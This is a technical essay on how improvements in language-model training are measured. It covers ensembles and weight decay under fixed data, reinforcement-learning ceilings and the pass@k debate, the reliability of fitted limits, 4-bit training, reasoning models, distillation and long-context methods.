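A developer with spare compute and no new text can train on the same text more times or train a bigger model. Both eventually raised the loss because the models overfitted, memorising details of the training text that didn't help them predict new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes over the text tuned for each. The lowest loss this standard recipe reached was 3.75.

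Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. The usual setting is 0.1, but the largest models needed 3.2. Once Kim and colleagues had tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each size, bigger models were always better, and the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The fitted limit is 3.43. At 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the curve is already down to 3.47, so the extrapolation is short.

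They then trained several models of 300 million parameters on the same text, with different random starting points and data orders, and averaged their predictions. Each member of this ensemble makes some errors of its own, which averaging cancels. The part of the loss that averaging can remove falls roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of members. A single model had a loss of 3.57, and the fitted limit as members are added is 3.34, so an ensemble of three should reach about 3.42. An ensemble of three did beat 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size.

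| Recipe | What grows | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Passes and model size, until they stop helping | 3.75 (best result) |
| Tuned weight decay | Model size | 3.43 (fitted limit) |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | Number of members | 3.34 (fitted limit) |
| The same, with settings tuned for large ensembles | Number of members | 3.27 (fitted limit) |
| Joint recipe | Members and their size | 3.17 (fitted limit) |

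Large ensembles do better when each member trains for more passes over the data, and with less weight decay, than would be best for a single model, so that each member overfits a little more. Members can also be too small. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models have a higher (worse) fitted limit on loss than a single large model.

Every limit in the table holds only for a fixed dataset. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve of loss against data for each recipe. As data grows, the curves approach nearly the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96, and the loss above that floor falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24. If the common floor is taken as 1.92, the standard recipe is 1.83 above it at 200 million tokens and the joint recipe is 1.25 above it, a ratio of 1.46. To match the joint recipe, the standard recipe therefore needs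 about 1.46^(1/0.235), or five, times as much data. Kim and colleagues estimate 5.17 times.

The joint recipe therefore raises the ceiling for developers who have run out of text and improves data efficiency for those who can get more. If the supply of web text keeps growing by 3 per cent a year, it will take about 56 years to grow 5.17-fold, so the supply is a practical limit for a developer who already uses all of it. It is uncertain whether the factor stays near five at frontier scale, since Beam's training mixture had more than 8,000 times as many distinct tokens as the largest dataset in these experiments.

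An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model, but a single model can keep most of its advantage. Kim and colleagues generated new text with an eight-member ensemble that had a loss of 3.32, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model reached a loss of 3.36, which is also below 3.43. A model of this size can therefore learn more from 200 million tokens than it does when trained on them directly.

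Ensembles also helped when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with a published recipe. But about half of the ensemble's advantage over the same recipe at 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, which a single model can use too.

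Ensembles may be worthwhile even when data is plentiful. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* predicts that beyond some scale, an ensemble with more members will have a lower loss than one with fewer, larger members trained with the same total compute, if the fitted laws still hold at that scale.

**Slowrun.** The company Q Labs has turned the same problem into a challenge, NanoGPT Slowrun, with 100 million tokens of web text. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ensemble of eight models with 1.8 billion parameters each. Each model is trained for 32 passes over the data, for a total of 256. The ensemble reaches a loss of 3.0476, and the challenge's reference recipe would need about ten times as much data to match it. This factor of about ten is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because the reference recipes differ.

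Their own method gets many models out of a few training runs:

1. Raise the learning rate and lower it again every two passes, and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle.
2. After the first few cycles, train each new copy to match the previous copy's probabilities as well as the text.
3. Use a small amount of text kept out of training to decide how much weight each copy gets in the final average.

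With the same 256 passes, the loss fell to 3.0034 and data efficiency was 12 times the reference's. With 960 passes, the loss fell to 2.9870 and data efficiency was 12.9 times the reference's. The method matched the original ensemble after 56 passes, 4.6 times fewer. The saving in compute is somewhat smaller, because running the previous copy adds up to a third more arithmetic per pass unless the program stores that copy's predictions.

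Mandal and colleagues didn't fit a limit to either method, so their results show an efficiency gain but don't show whether the ceiling moved. Nearly quadrupling the passes lowered the loss by only 0.016, which suggests that this recipe is close to its limit. The best results also come from averaging 128 or more copies, each of which has to process every token. The average score on three benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 66.0 per cent, but the standard error on each benchmark is at least 1 point, so this is weaker evidence than the loss.

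### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on a similar study of reinforcement learning. In most runs, a model with 8 billion parameters practised on about 52,000 mathematics problems while a program checked its final answers. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They fit the average pass rate R with

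R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is compute in chip-hours and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is a factor of 81 if B is 1 and a factor of 9 if B is 2. The worked example in the first section used this curve with R₀ = 0 and B = 1.

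Starting from a common recipe, Khatri and colleagues changed one choice at a time, in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours. Two choices clearly moved A:

- **The update rule**, which they call the loss type. It turns rewards into changes in the model's parameters. The DAPO rule ignores tokens whose probability has already changed by more than a set threshold. The CISPO rule keeps these tokens but caps their weight, and it had a much higher ceiling. With DAPO, the threshold itself also affected A.
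- **The precision of the last layer.** One program writes the answers and another trains the model, and rounding makes them disagree slightly about the probability of each token. The update rule divides one probability by the other, so these small differences distort it. Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

Other choices mainly changed B. With asynchronous generation, some chips keep generating answers while others update the model, and the generating chips receive the new parameters partway through an answer. This reduces idle time, and training reached a similar ceiling sooner. Three ways of normalising the rewards performed about equally well.

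The paper is inconsistent about some of these choices. Its abstract lists the curriculum (dropping problems the model already solves at least 90 per cent of the time) among the choices that mainly affect efficiency. But the detailed results report that the curriculum raises A, and an appendix reports that the asynchronous method does too. Three identical runs gave values of A that varied by about 0.02, so small differences in the ceiling are hard to establish.

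Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. This time every version had the same ceiling to within the margin of error, including the one that used the older update rule, DAPO, and the one without the 32-bit layer. Going back to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed A. The 32-bit layer matters a lot with DAPO-like rules and much less with CISPO, so its gain of 0.09 depends on the update rule used with it. Similarly, the gains from individual pretraining components did not multiply when the components were combined.

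The longer runs are also better evidence of the ceiling. With ScaleRL's fitted values, a run achieves about 70 per cent of its total gain in 4,000 chip-hours and 97 per cent in 16,000. The original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours, when too many answers hit the length limit, so it might never have reached its estimated ceiling.

Changes to the scale of the training moved A even in longer runs:

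| Run | A | C_mid in chip-hours | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| A larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer answers both reach their midpoint more than four times later, so anyone relying on a short test would reject them. Longer answers also use more compute per question, so part of their gain comes from a larger inference budget.

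### Pass@k and the base model

A is a ceiling on the average score per attempt. A model could approach it just by becoming more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. To test whether reinforcement learning does more than this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

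Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 5 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 80 per cent and lowers it on the second to 0.01 per cent. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3 to 40 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96 per cent for the base model and 51 per cent for the trained model.

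*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. As training went on, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model bounds what current reinforcement learning can achieve, whereas distillation from a stronger model can exceed that bound.

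If this is right, reinforcement learning saves compute at inference, because the trained model finds in one attempt answers that the base model needs many attempts to find. This is still very useful, because without a program that recognises correct answers, nobody can pick the one good attempt out of 256.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that when there are few possible answers, a model given enough attempts will eventually guess the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the base model reasoned validly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME 2024 competition, it did so on 5 of 6, with one unclear case left out. Programs also have to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by guessing. So guessing doesn't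 explain most of the base models' success, although the manual checks covered few problems.

**How new abilities could arise.** In the usual method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares the reward for each attempt with the average for that problem. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 attempts and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, all the attempts fail 98 per cent of the time. At a rate of 1 in a billion, the model will practically never succeed. The base model therefore limits what training can reinforce directly. But practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones until the model sometimes solves those too, and the dispute is largely about how far this process can go.

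One reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL, for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, and its results only partly support that reply. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The early rise contradicts the claim that coverage never grows, but the plateau suggests that longer training mostly adds reliability.

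The total can also hide both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved some of them, but it no longer solved an even larger number of other problems. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average still has a 37 per cent chance of failing all 256. The same caution applies to *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark made entirely of problems that the base model fails to solve within a realistic number of attempts.

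Another reply is that a model can learn to combine skills it already has, and so solve problems that need several at once. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after training on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the game Countdown, where the player has to make a target number out of given numbers. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they had not practised. Both results show generalisation, but neither shows that the base model could not have found the same solutions with many attempts.

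*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this kind of learning in chains of algebra problems. If the model had first seen worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. This conflicts with an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills, so the result seems to depend on the task.

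*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In experiments with controlled pretraining data, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining does heavily cover the tasks in standard mathematics and programming tests, which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no gain. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) fits this account. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised pass@32, but slightly lowered it if the model had already studied solutions to the same questions.

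A developer can also use outside help to bring problems within a model's reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave the model a teacher's guidance on a few problems just beyond its ability, so that some attempts succeeded. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did. However, the extra information came from the teacher, as it does in distillation. Whether a model can keep expanding the range of problems it can solve without such help matters for self-training loops, which a later section discusses.

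**The effect varied with the task, model and training data.** *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two base models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before this training, both of Qwen's scores rose, pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On AIME 2025, coverage rose for one model and fell for the other. On a set of programming contests, adding programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the change.

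Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. Over 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.2 strategies per question before training and 2.7 afterwards. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that the base model never used in its 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

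They prove that a model can gain or lose coverage at any k just by changing how often it uses strategies it already has. If a model solves a problem in 1 of every 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 10 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 1 in 500, that chance rises to 87 per cent, with no new strategy. The BoxNet result may therefore be the same kind of efficiency gain that Yue and colleagues described, on a task where the base model's successes were too rare to show up in 1,024 attempts.

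A test with a finite k cannot show whether a solution was absent or only rare. A language model gives every token some probability, so even an untrained model would eventually write a correct answer with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that success within a realistic number of attempts is what matters. At each step, they sample only from the most likely tokens, which together have 95 per cent of the probability, and Cheng and colleagues use the same setting by default. If training pushes a token out of this group, any solution that needs it at that step becomes impossible under the test, although the model still gives that solution some probability.

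These experiments show that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do within a practical number of attempts, but they don't establish that it reaches solutions the base model could never produce. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could spend the whole compute budget for training and testing on extra attempts by the base model and see whether it catches up on tasks like BoxNet.

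### How reliable fitted limits are

The estimate of a ceiling can depend heavily on the formula. Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL with large batches for 100,000 chip-hours and fitted a sigmoid and a power law, A − D/C^B, to the first half of the run. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. The power law gave 1.0 when they fitted it from 1,500 chip-hours on and 0.74 when they started at 5,000. The two formulas become the same at high compute, and the power law gives the right answer if the fit uses only data from there, but by then the ceiling is already visible in the run.

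The sigmoid's successful forecast was also a fairly easy test. By the fitted curve, the run had made 93 per cent of its gain at 50,000 chip-hours and 98 per cent at 100,000, so the forecast covered only the last few per cent. The fitting program also considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, though this probably did no harm here, because the estimate of 0.645 is well inside that range.

Early in a run, the data hardly constrain the ceiling at all. Take two curves for the gain in score, with compute C in arbitrary units:

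| Compute | 0.3 / (1 + 1/C) | 0.6 / (1 + 3/C^(2/3)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| 100 | 0.297 | 0.527 |

The two curves differ by less than 0.01 over a fourfold range of compute, even though one ceiling is twice the other. That difference is smaller than the variation between identical runs in Khatri and colleagues' study. At C = 1 the curves have the same height and slope, and differ only in how they bend.

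For the same reason, a straight line often fits just as well. Several developers report that scores rise by a constant amount each time compute doubles, a pattern with no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a sigmoid and this log-linear rule to the first 200 steps of two runs. The fits were often nearly indistinguishable, and on average each explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. They then continued both runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. A run without a visible plateau is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling, and the straight line has to fail eventually because no score can exceed 100 per cent.

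That bound on scores also causes the opposite error. Suppose a model's ability grows by a fixed amount with every doubling of compute, without limit, and its chance of solving a problem is a logistic function of its ability. The score is then exactly 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), the sigmoid with A = 1 and R₀ = 0. The score flattens only because the model already solves nearly every problem on the test, and a harder test would show continued progress.

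A ceiling well below 1, such as 0.645, needs another explanation. Some problems may have wrong reference answers, need solutions longer than the length limit allows, or be too hard for this model. The ceiling is higher for longer answers and for the larger model, which suggests that the length limit and the model's ability account for at least part of the gap.

Loss has no such upper bound on performance, but the pretraining estimates have other weaknesses. Kim and colleagues fit three unknown numbers to results from four model sizes. When they repeated the fit with different random seeds, the limit changed by at most 0.02, small compared with the difference between 3.43 and 3.75. The joint recipe's limit of 3.17 is less certain because they extrapolated twice, first to infinitely many ensemble members at each model size and then to infinite model size. The best ensemble they trained, five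 models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe, compared with 5.17 times for the fitted limit.

Comparing a measured result with a fitted limit is safer than comparing two fitted limits. The eight-member ensemble's measured loss of 3.32 is 0.11 below the estimated limit for single models, a gap more than five times the variation between seeds. This comparison would be misleading only if the single-model curve were wrong, since it doesn't use the curve fitted to the ensembles.

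Even an accurate fit describes only the settings that the researchers tried. With the standard recipe, a model trained on 200 million tokens could not reach a loss below 3.75, however much compute was used. Kim and colleagues lowered this limit by 0.32, mainly by changing the weight decay, a setting already in the recipe that most developers had left at 0.1.

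## Improvements that belong to more than one kind

Khatri and colleagues' 32-bit last layer raised the ceiling under one update rule but made little difference under another, so an improvement's kind can depend on the rest of the recipe. Its kind can also depend on whether researchers measure resources in FLOP, chip-hours or money, and on which inputs they hold fixed.

### The Transformer

The Transformer improves on the LSTM in at least two of the three ways, and perhaps all three. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, while a Transformer in training processes every token of a text at once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used batches of 512 texts with 1,024 tokens each for most of its runs. In each layer, a Transformer can process all 524,288 tokens of such a batch together. An LSTM processes 512 at a time, one from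 each text, and needs 1,024 consecutive steps. If eight B200 chips split the LSTM's batch and read the parameters from main memory at every step, each chip does 64 FLOP per byte, less than a quarter of what it needs to reach its peak rate.

This part of the Transformer's advantage is a throughput gain. Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP, so the growing compute-equivalent gain they found over the LSTM doesn't include it. The Transformer's lead would be larger in chip-hours, though bigger batches would reduce the difference by keeping the LSTM's chips busier.

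Kaplan and colleagues also found that LSTMs matched Transformers with the same number of parameters on early tokens in a passage, but did worse on later tokens, where there is more context to use. The size of the gain therefore depends on the length of the test passages.

It's less clear that the Transformer has a higher ceiling. A fixed memory limits how well an LSTM can do on tasks such as copying, but developers normally enlarge the memory along with the network. Gundlach and colleagues fitted both scaling curves with the same irreducible loss, so they assumed equal ceilings rather than testing for a difference.

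### Four-bit training

A throughput gain leaves the function unchanged except for rounding, and 4-bit arithmetic rounds heavily. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 12, the factor is 2 and the available sizes are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. A 9 must then become 8 or 12. For gradients, the program chooses at random, with a 3/4 chance of 8, so that the average is still 9.

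With 4-bit numbers, the matrix units of a GB200 chip run four times as fast as with 16-bit numbers, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). NVIDIA's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1 per cent of an 8-bit run's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher. Most benchmark scores were close, but the programming average was 56.7, compared with 59.5 for the 8-bit run. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap in loss from 16-bit training of under 1 per cent for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6 per cent for one with 8 billion.

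Such gaps in loss are small, but closing them takes a lot of compute. On an 8-billion-parameter model, NVFP4 ended about 1.5 per cent above the 16-bit loss and a rival 4-bit format, MXFP4, about 2.5 per cent above it. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more text to match NVFP4, so closing a gap of one percentage point took about a third more compute. Suppose a 4-bit recipe ends 1 per cent above the 16-bit loss and would also need 36 per cent more text to close the gap. Its compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP is 1/1.36, or 0.74, which makes it worse than the method it replaces. But it would still save chip-hours. If 85 per cent of the work runs four times as fast and the rest stays at 16-bit speed, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 2.8, and dividing by 1.36 leaves a gain of 2.0. A real run would gain less, because attention also stays at higher precision.

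Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, put the trade-off into a scaling formula:

L = (A / (N × e_N)^α + B / (D × e_D)^β)^γ + E

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The efficiencies e_N and e_D lie between 0 and 1. Lower precision in the forward pass, which makes the predictions, has the same effect as shrinking the model, and lower precision in the backward pass has the same effect as training on less text. The irreducible loss E is the same at every precision. In this formula, 4-bit training lowers the ceiling only if the model's size is fixed, because a larger model can make up for the lost parameters but more text can't.

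Castro and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 30 to 200 million parameters, and it doesn't account for a problem that has appeared in larger runs. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer quantised to 4 bits, and training broke down after 300 billion tokens. A close variant of this recipe had worked on small models and short runs. When they kept the last 15 per cent of the network at 16 bits, the model trained stably for a trillion tokens, and its final loss was less than 1.2 per cent above that of 16-bit training. The fully 4-bit recipe may therefore have a ceiling that a slower, mixed recipe removes.

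Four-bit training also complicates the formula C = u × p × H, because a chip's peak rate p depends on the number format. If a program runs at 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak and doubles its speed by switching to 4 bits, it reaches only 20 per cent of the 4-bit peak, which is four times as high, so its utilisation u halves. Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that an outsider would attribute such a gain to better chips. Counting it as algorithmic progress too would therefore be double counting.

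### Reasoning models

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining compute reasoning training is worth. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave values between 1× and 100×, centred on about 10×. The training and longer thinking each contributed roughly half of that gain, a factor of about 3 each.

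Ho and Berg think reasoning training added less than 20 per cent to training compute, so it is a large compute-efficiency gain when measured in training FLOP. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

To compare total costs, suppose a developer can add reasoning for 1.2 times the training compute and 40 times the compute per answer. The alternative is to pretrain a new model with ten times the compute. If parameters and data grow equally, that model is about 3.2 times as large, and so is the compute for each answer. Let x be the compute the original model would spend on all its answers, as a share of its training compute. The two options cost the same when

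1.2 + 40x = 10 + 3.2x

which gives x = 0.24. A developer who expects to serve more answers than that would use less compute by training the larger model.

However, that option may not exist. Ho and Berg warn that when the estimated gain is very large, the equivalent pretraining run is a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text for it. With data fixed, an apparent huge efficiency gain may be a ceiling gain, which is also consistent with the theory of written steps.

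The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. The estimates leave out other pretraining progress over the same period, so the true gain could be larger.

### Distillation

Davidson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to imitate detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca took about 8.2 × 10²² FLOP in total and roughly matched ChatGPT, which they think took ten times as much. Their estimate leaves out the compute used to train the teacher models. By common estimates GPT-4 alone took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and adding all of it to Orca's total lowers the gain from 10 to 0.04. The gain would exceed 1 only if GPT-4's compute were divided among at least 28 models like Orca.

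A developer who has already trained the teacher to sell access to it needs little extra compute to train a student, but leaving out the teacher's compute is a mistake when estimating how much the whole field needs to reach a new capability.

Counting compute per answer gives a different result, because a small student takes less compute to run than its teacher, however one divides up the training compute. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen by about 3× a year.

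Distillation can raise the ceiling of a small model trained on a fixed dataset, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But Davidson and colleagues note that the largest models have no better model to learn from.

### Longer texts

While a Transformer generates text, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token, in each layer and in each attention head (one of several copies of the attention operation that run side by side). A model with 60 layers, 64 heads per layer, and 128 numbers in each key and value needs about 2 megabytes per token, at two bytes per number. The keys and values for a text of 200,000 tokens take up about 390 gigabytes, more than a B200 GPU can hold. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces this to about 6 gigabytes by making all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values.

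In the original translation tests, as summarised by Sanderson and colleagues, training took about the same time per token with either method, but the time to write each token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Predictions became slightly less accurate. The gain is therefore a factor of about 12 in the chip time needed to write answers, and 1 or a little less in training. On a machine with fixed memory, the new method can also run tasks that the old one can't. The old method's ceiling exists only while the hardware is fixed, because a developer with money for more chips could still run those tasks the old way.

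FlashAttention has a similar effect without changing the function. It avoids storing the table of attention scores, which for a million tokens would hold 10¹² numbers, or 2 terabytes, per head. Sanderson and colleagues credit the first version with handling texts about four times as long as before. FlashAttention is a throughput gain by definition, but it also raises the limit on text length when memory is fixed.

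The amount of arithmetic per token also grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to the other work per token, where n is the length of the text and d is the width of the network. With d = 4,096, attention adds 2 per cent at 1,000 tokens and multiplies the work by about 21 at a million. In sparse attention, each token attends to only about √n others, which reduces the scores per token from a million to a thousand in a million-token text. It can save little on short texts. When Sanderson and colleagues trained small models with sparse attention, its compute-equivalent gain was 0.52 for a model of about 50 million parameters and 0.96 for one of about 110 million.

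Other long-context methods save training compute. YaRN, for example, adapts attention layers trained on short texts so that they need much less further training on long ones. Byrnes thinks long-context methods are probably very important but doesn't know how to quantify their benefit. The usual measure is loss averaged over short passages, which doesn't reflect benefits that appear only in long texts.

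### Three other classifications

Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mostly at large scale. Each category can include more than one of the three kinds. FlashAttention and layer normalisation are both compute-independent in their scheme, although FlashAttention saves time and layer normalisation saves FLOP. The scheme also does not separate a method with a steeper curve from one with a higher ceiling.

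Their own measurements don't fit the compute-independent label very well either. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.5 on the smaller model but only 1.8 on the larger. By their definition, a compute-independent gain should have stayed about the same. The difference may be noise, since they used only two model sizes and short training runs, but the results are weak support for calling the gain independent of scale.

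Byrnes sorts improvements into five categories, mostly by what developers change:

- the core learning algorithm, including the network design and optimiser
- methods that make long texts practical
- optimisations for particular hardware, such as FlashAttention and low precision
- better data, including distillation
- changes that efficiency doesn't measure well, such as reasoning and the use of tools

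His optimisations are close to throughput gains, and he makes the same argument that they have a limit. He adds that the choice of baseline can hide them. Suppose a company's utilisation falls from 60 to 40 per cent when it connects more chips, and its engineers bring it back to 60. They have made the program 1.5 times as fast, but anyone comparing one year with the next sees no change in utilisation.

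As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks for about $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He splits this factor of 600 into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisations and 8 for data. The optimisations are a throughput gain of 2.5, and the learning algorithms and data together are a compute-efficiency gain of 40. The comparison can't show a ceiling gain, because it only measures the cost of matching an old result. He chose the factors to show that his account could fit, so they aren't measurements.

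Byrnes also estimates that learning algorithms have improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, apart from the Transformer. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* credits the optimiser Muon alone with about 2× and finds a gain of more than 10× on one benchmark without distillation or machine-written text. In carefully tuned comparisons, Muon's gain is between 1.1× and 1.6×, and better filtering of ordinary text could explain part of the benchmark result. Byrnes has no experience of training language models, says he wrote the essay quickly, and asks for corrections.

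| Method | Three kinds | Sanderson and colleagues | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Throughput; ceiling on text length if memory is fixed | Compute-independent | Optimisation |
| Layer normalisation | Compute efficiency | Compute-independent | Learning algorithm |
| Mixture of experts | Compute efficiency | Compute-dependent | Learning algorithm |
| Multi-query attention | Faster writing; ceiling on text length if memory is fixed | Compute-dependent | Long texts |
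| Distillation | Compute efficiency, if the teacher is free | Not covered | Data |
| Reasoning training | Compute efficiency, perhaps also ceiling | Not covered | Not measured well by efficiency |

Davidson and colleagues cover only what developers do after pretraining, which they sort into tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among solutions, and data for further training. They list the compute used per answer separately, so their scheme shows trade-offs between training and use more clearly than the other two. One scaffold, for example, had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but used about 80 times as much compute per answer.

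Davidson and colleagues give no figure for the gain from many scaffolds. A bare language model cannot play Minecraft or run a chemistry experiment, and no amount of extra pretraining would let it match a model with the right program around it. Those are ceiling gains in the terms used here. Other estimates are very large. For Minerva, a model trained further on scientific papers, a simple extrapolation gives a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark from that training combined with a vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues find some of these estimates implausible, and they warn that a very high value can simply mean that extra compute does little for the old method on that test.

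### How one kind leads to another

A throughput gain can lead to a much larger gain of another kind by making bigger experiments possible. Suppose a new method's compute-equivalent gain over the standard one is (C/10²⁰)^(1/3), where C is training compute in FLOP, so the two are equally efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer who can run tests of only 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP measures a gain of 0.79 and drops the method. If engineers make the training program four times as fast, the same chip-hours provide 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The developer then measures a gain of 1.26 and adopts the method, which has a gain of 10 in a full run of 10²³ FLOP. A compute-efficiency gain that applies to both methods would help in the same way.

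Forethought argues that larger runs also make such methods harder to miss. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a bad implementation might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, which would be easy to notice. Reasoning training may be another such method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests it would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

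How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. Davidson adds that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer of the world's experiments are close to frontier scale. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain.

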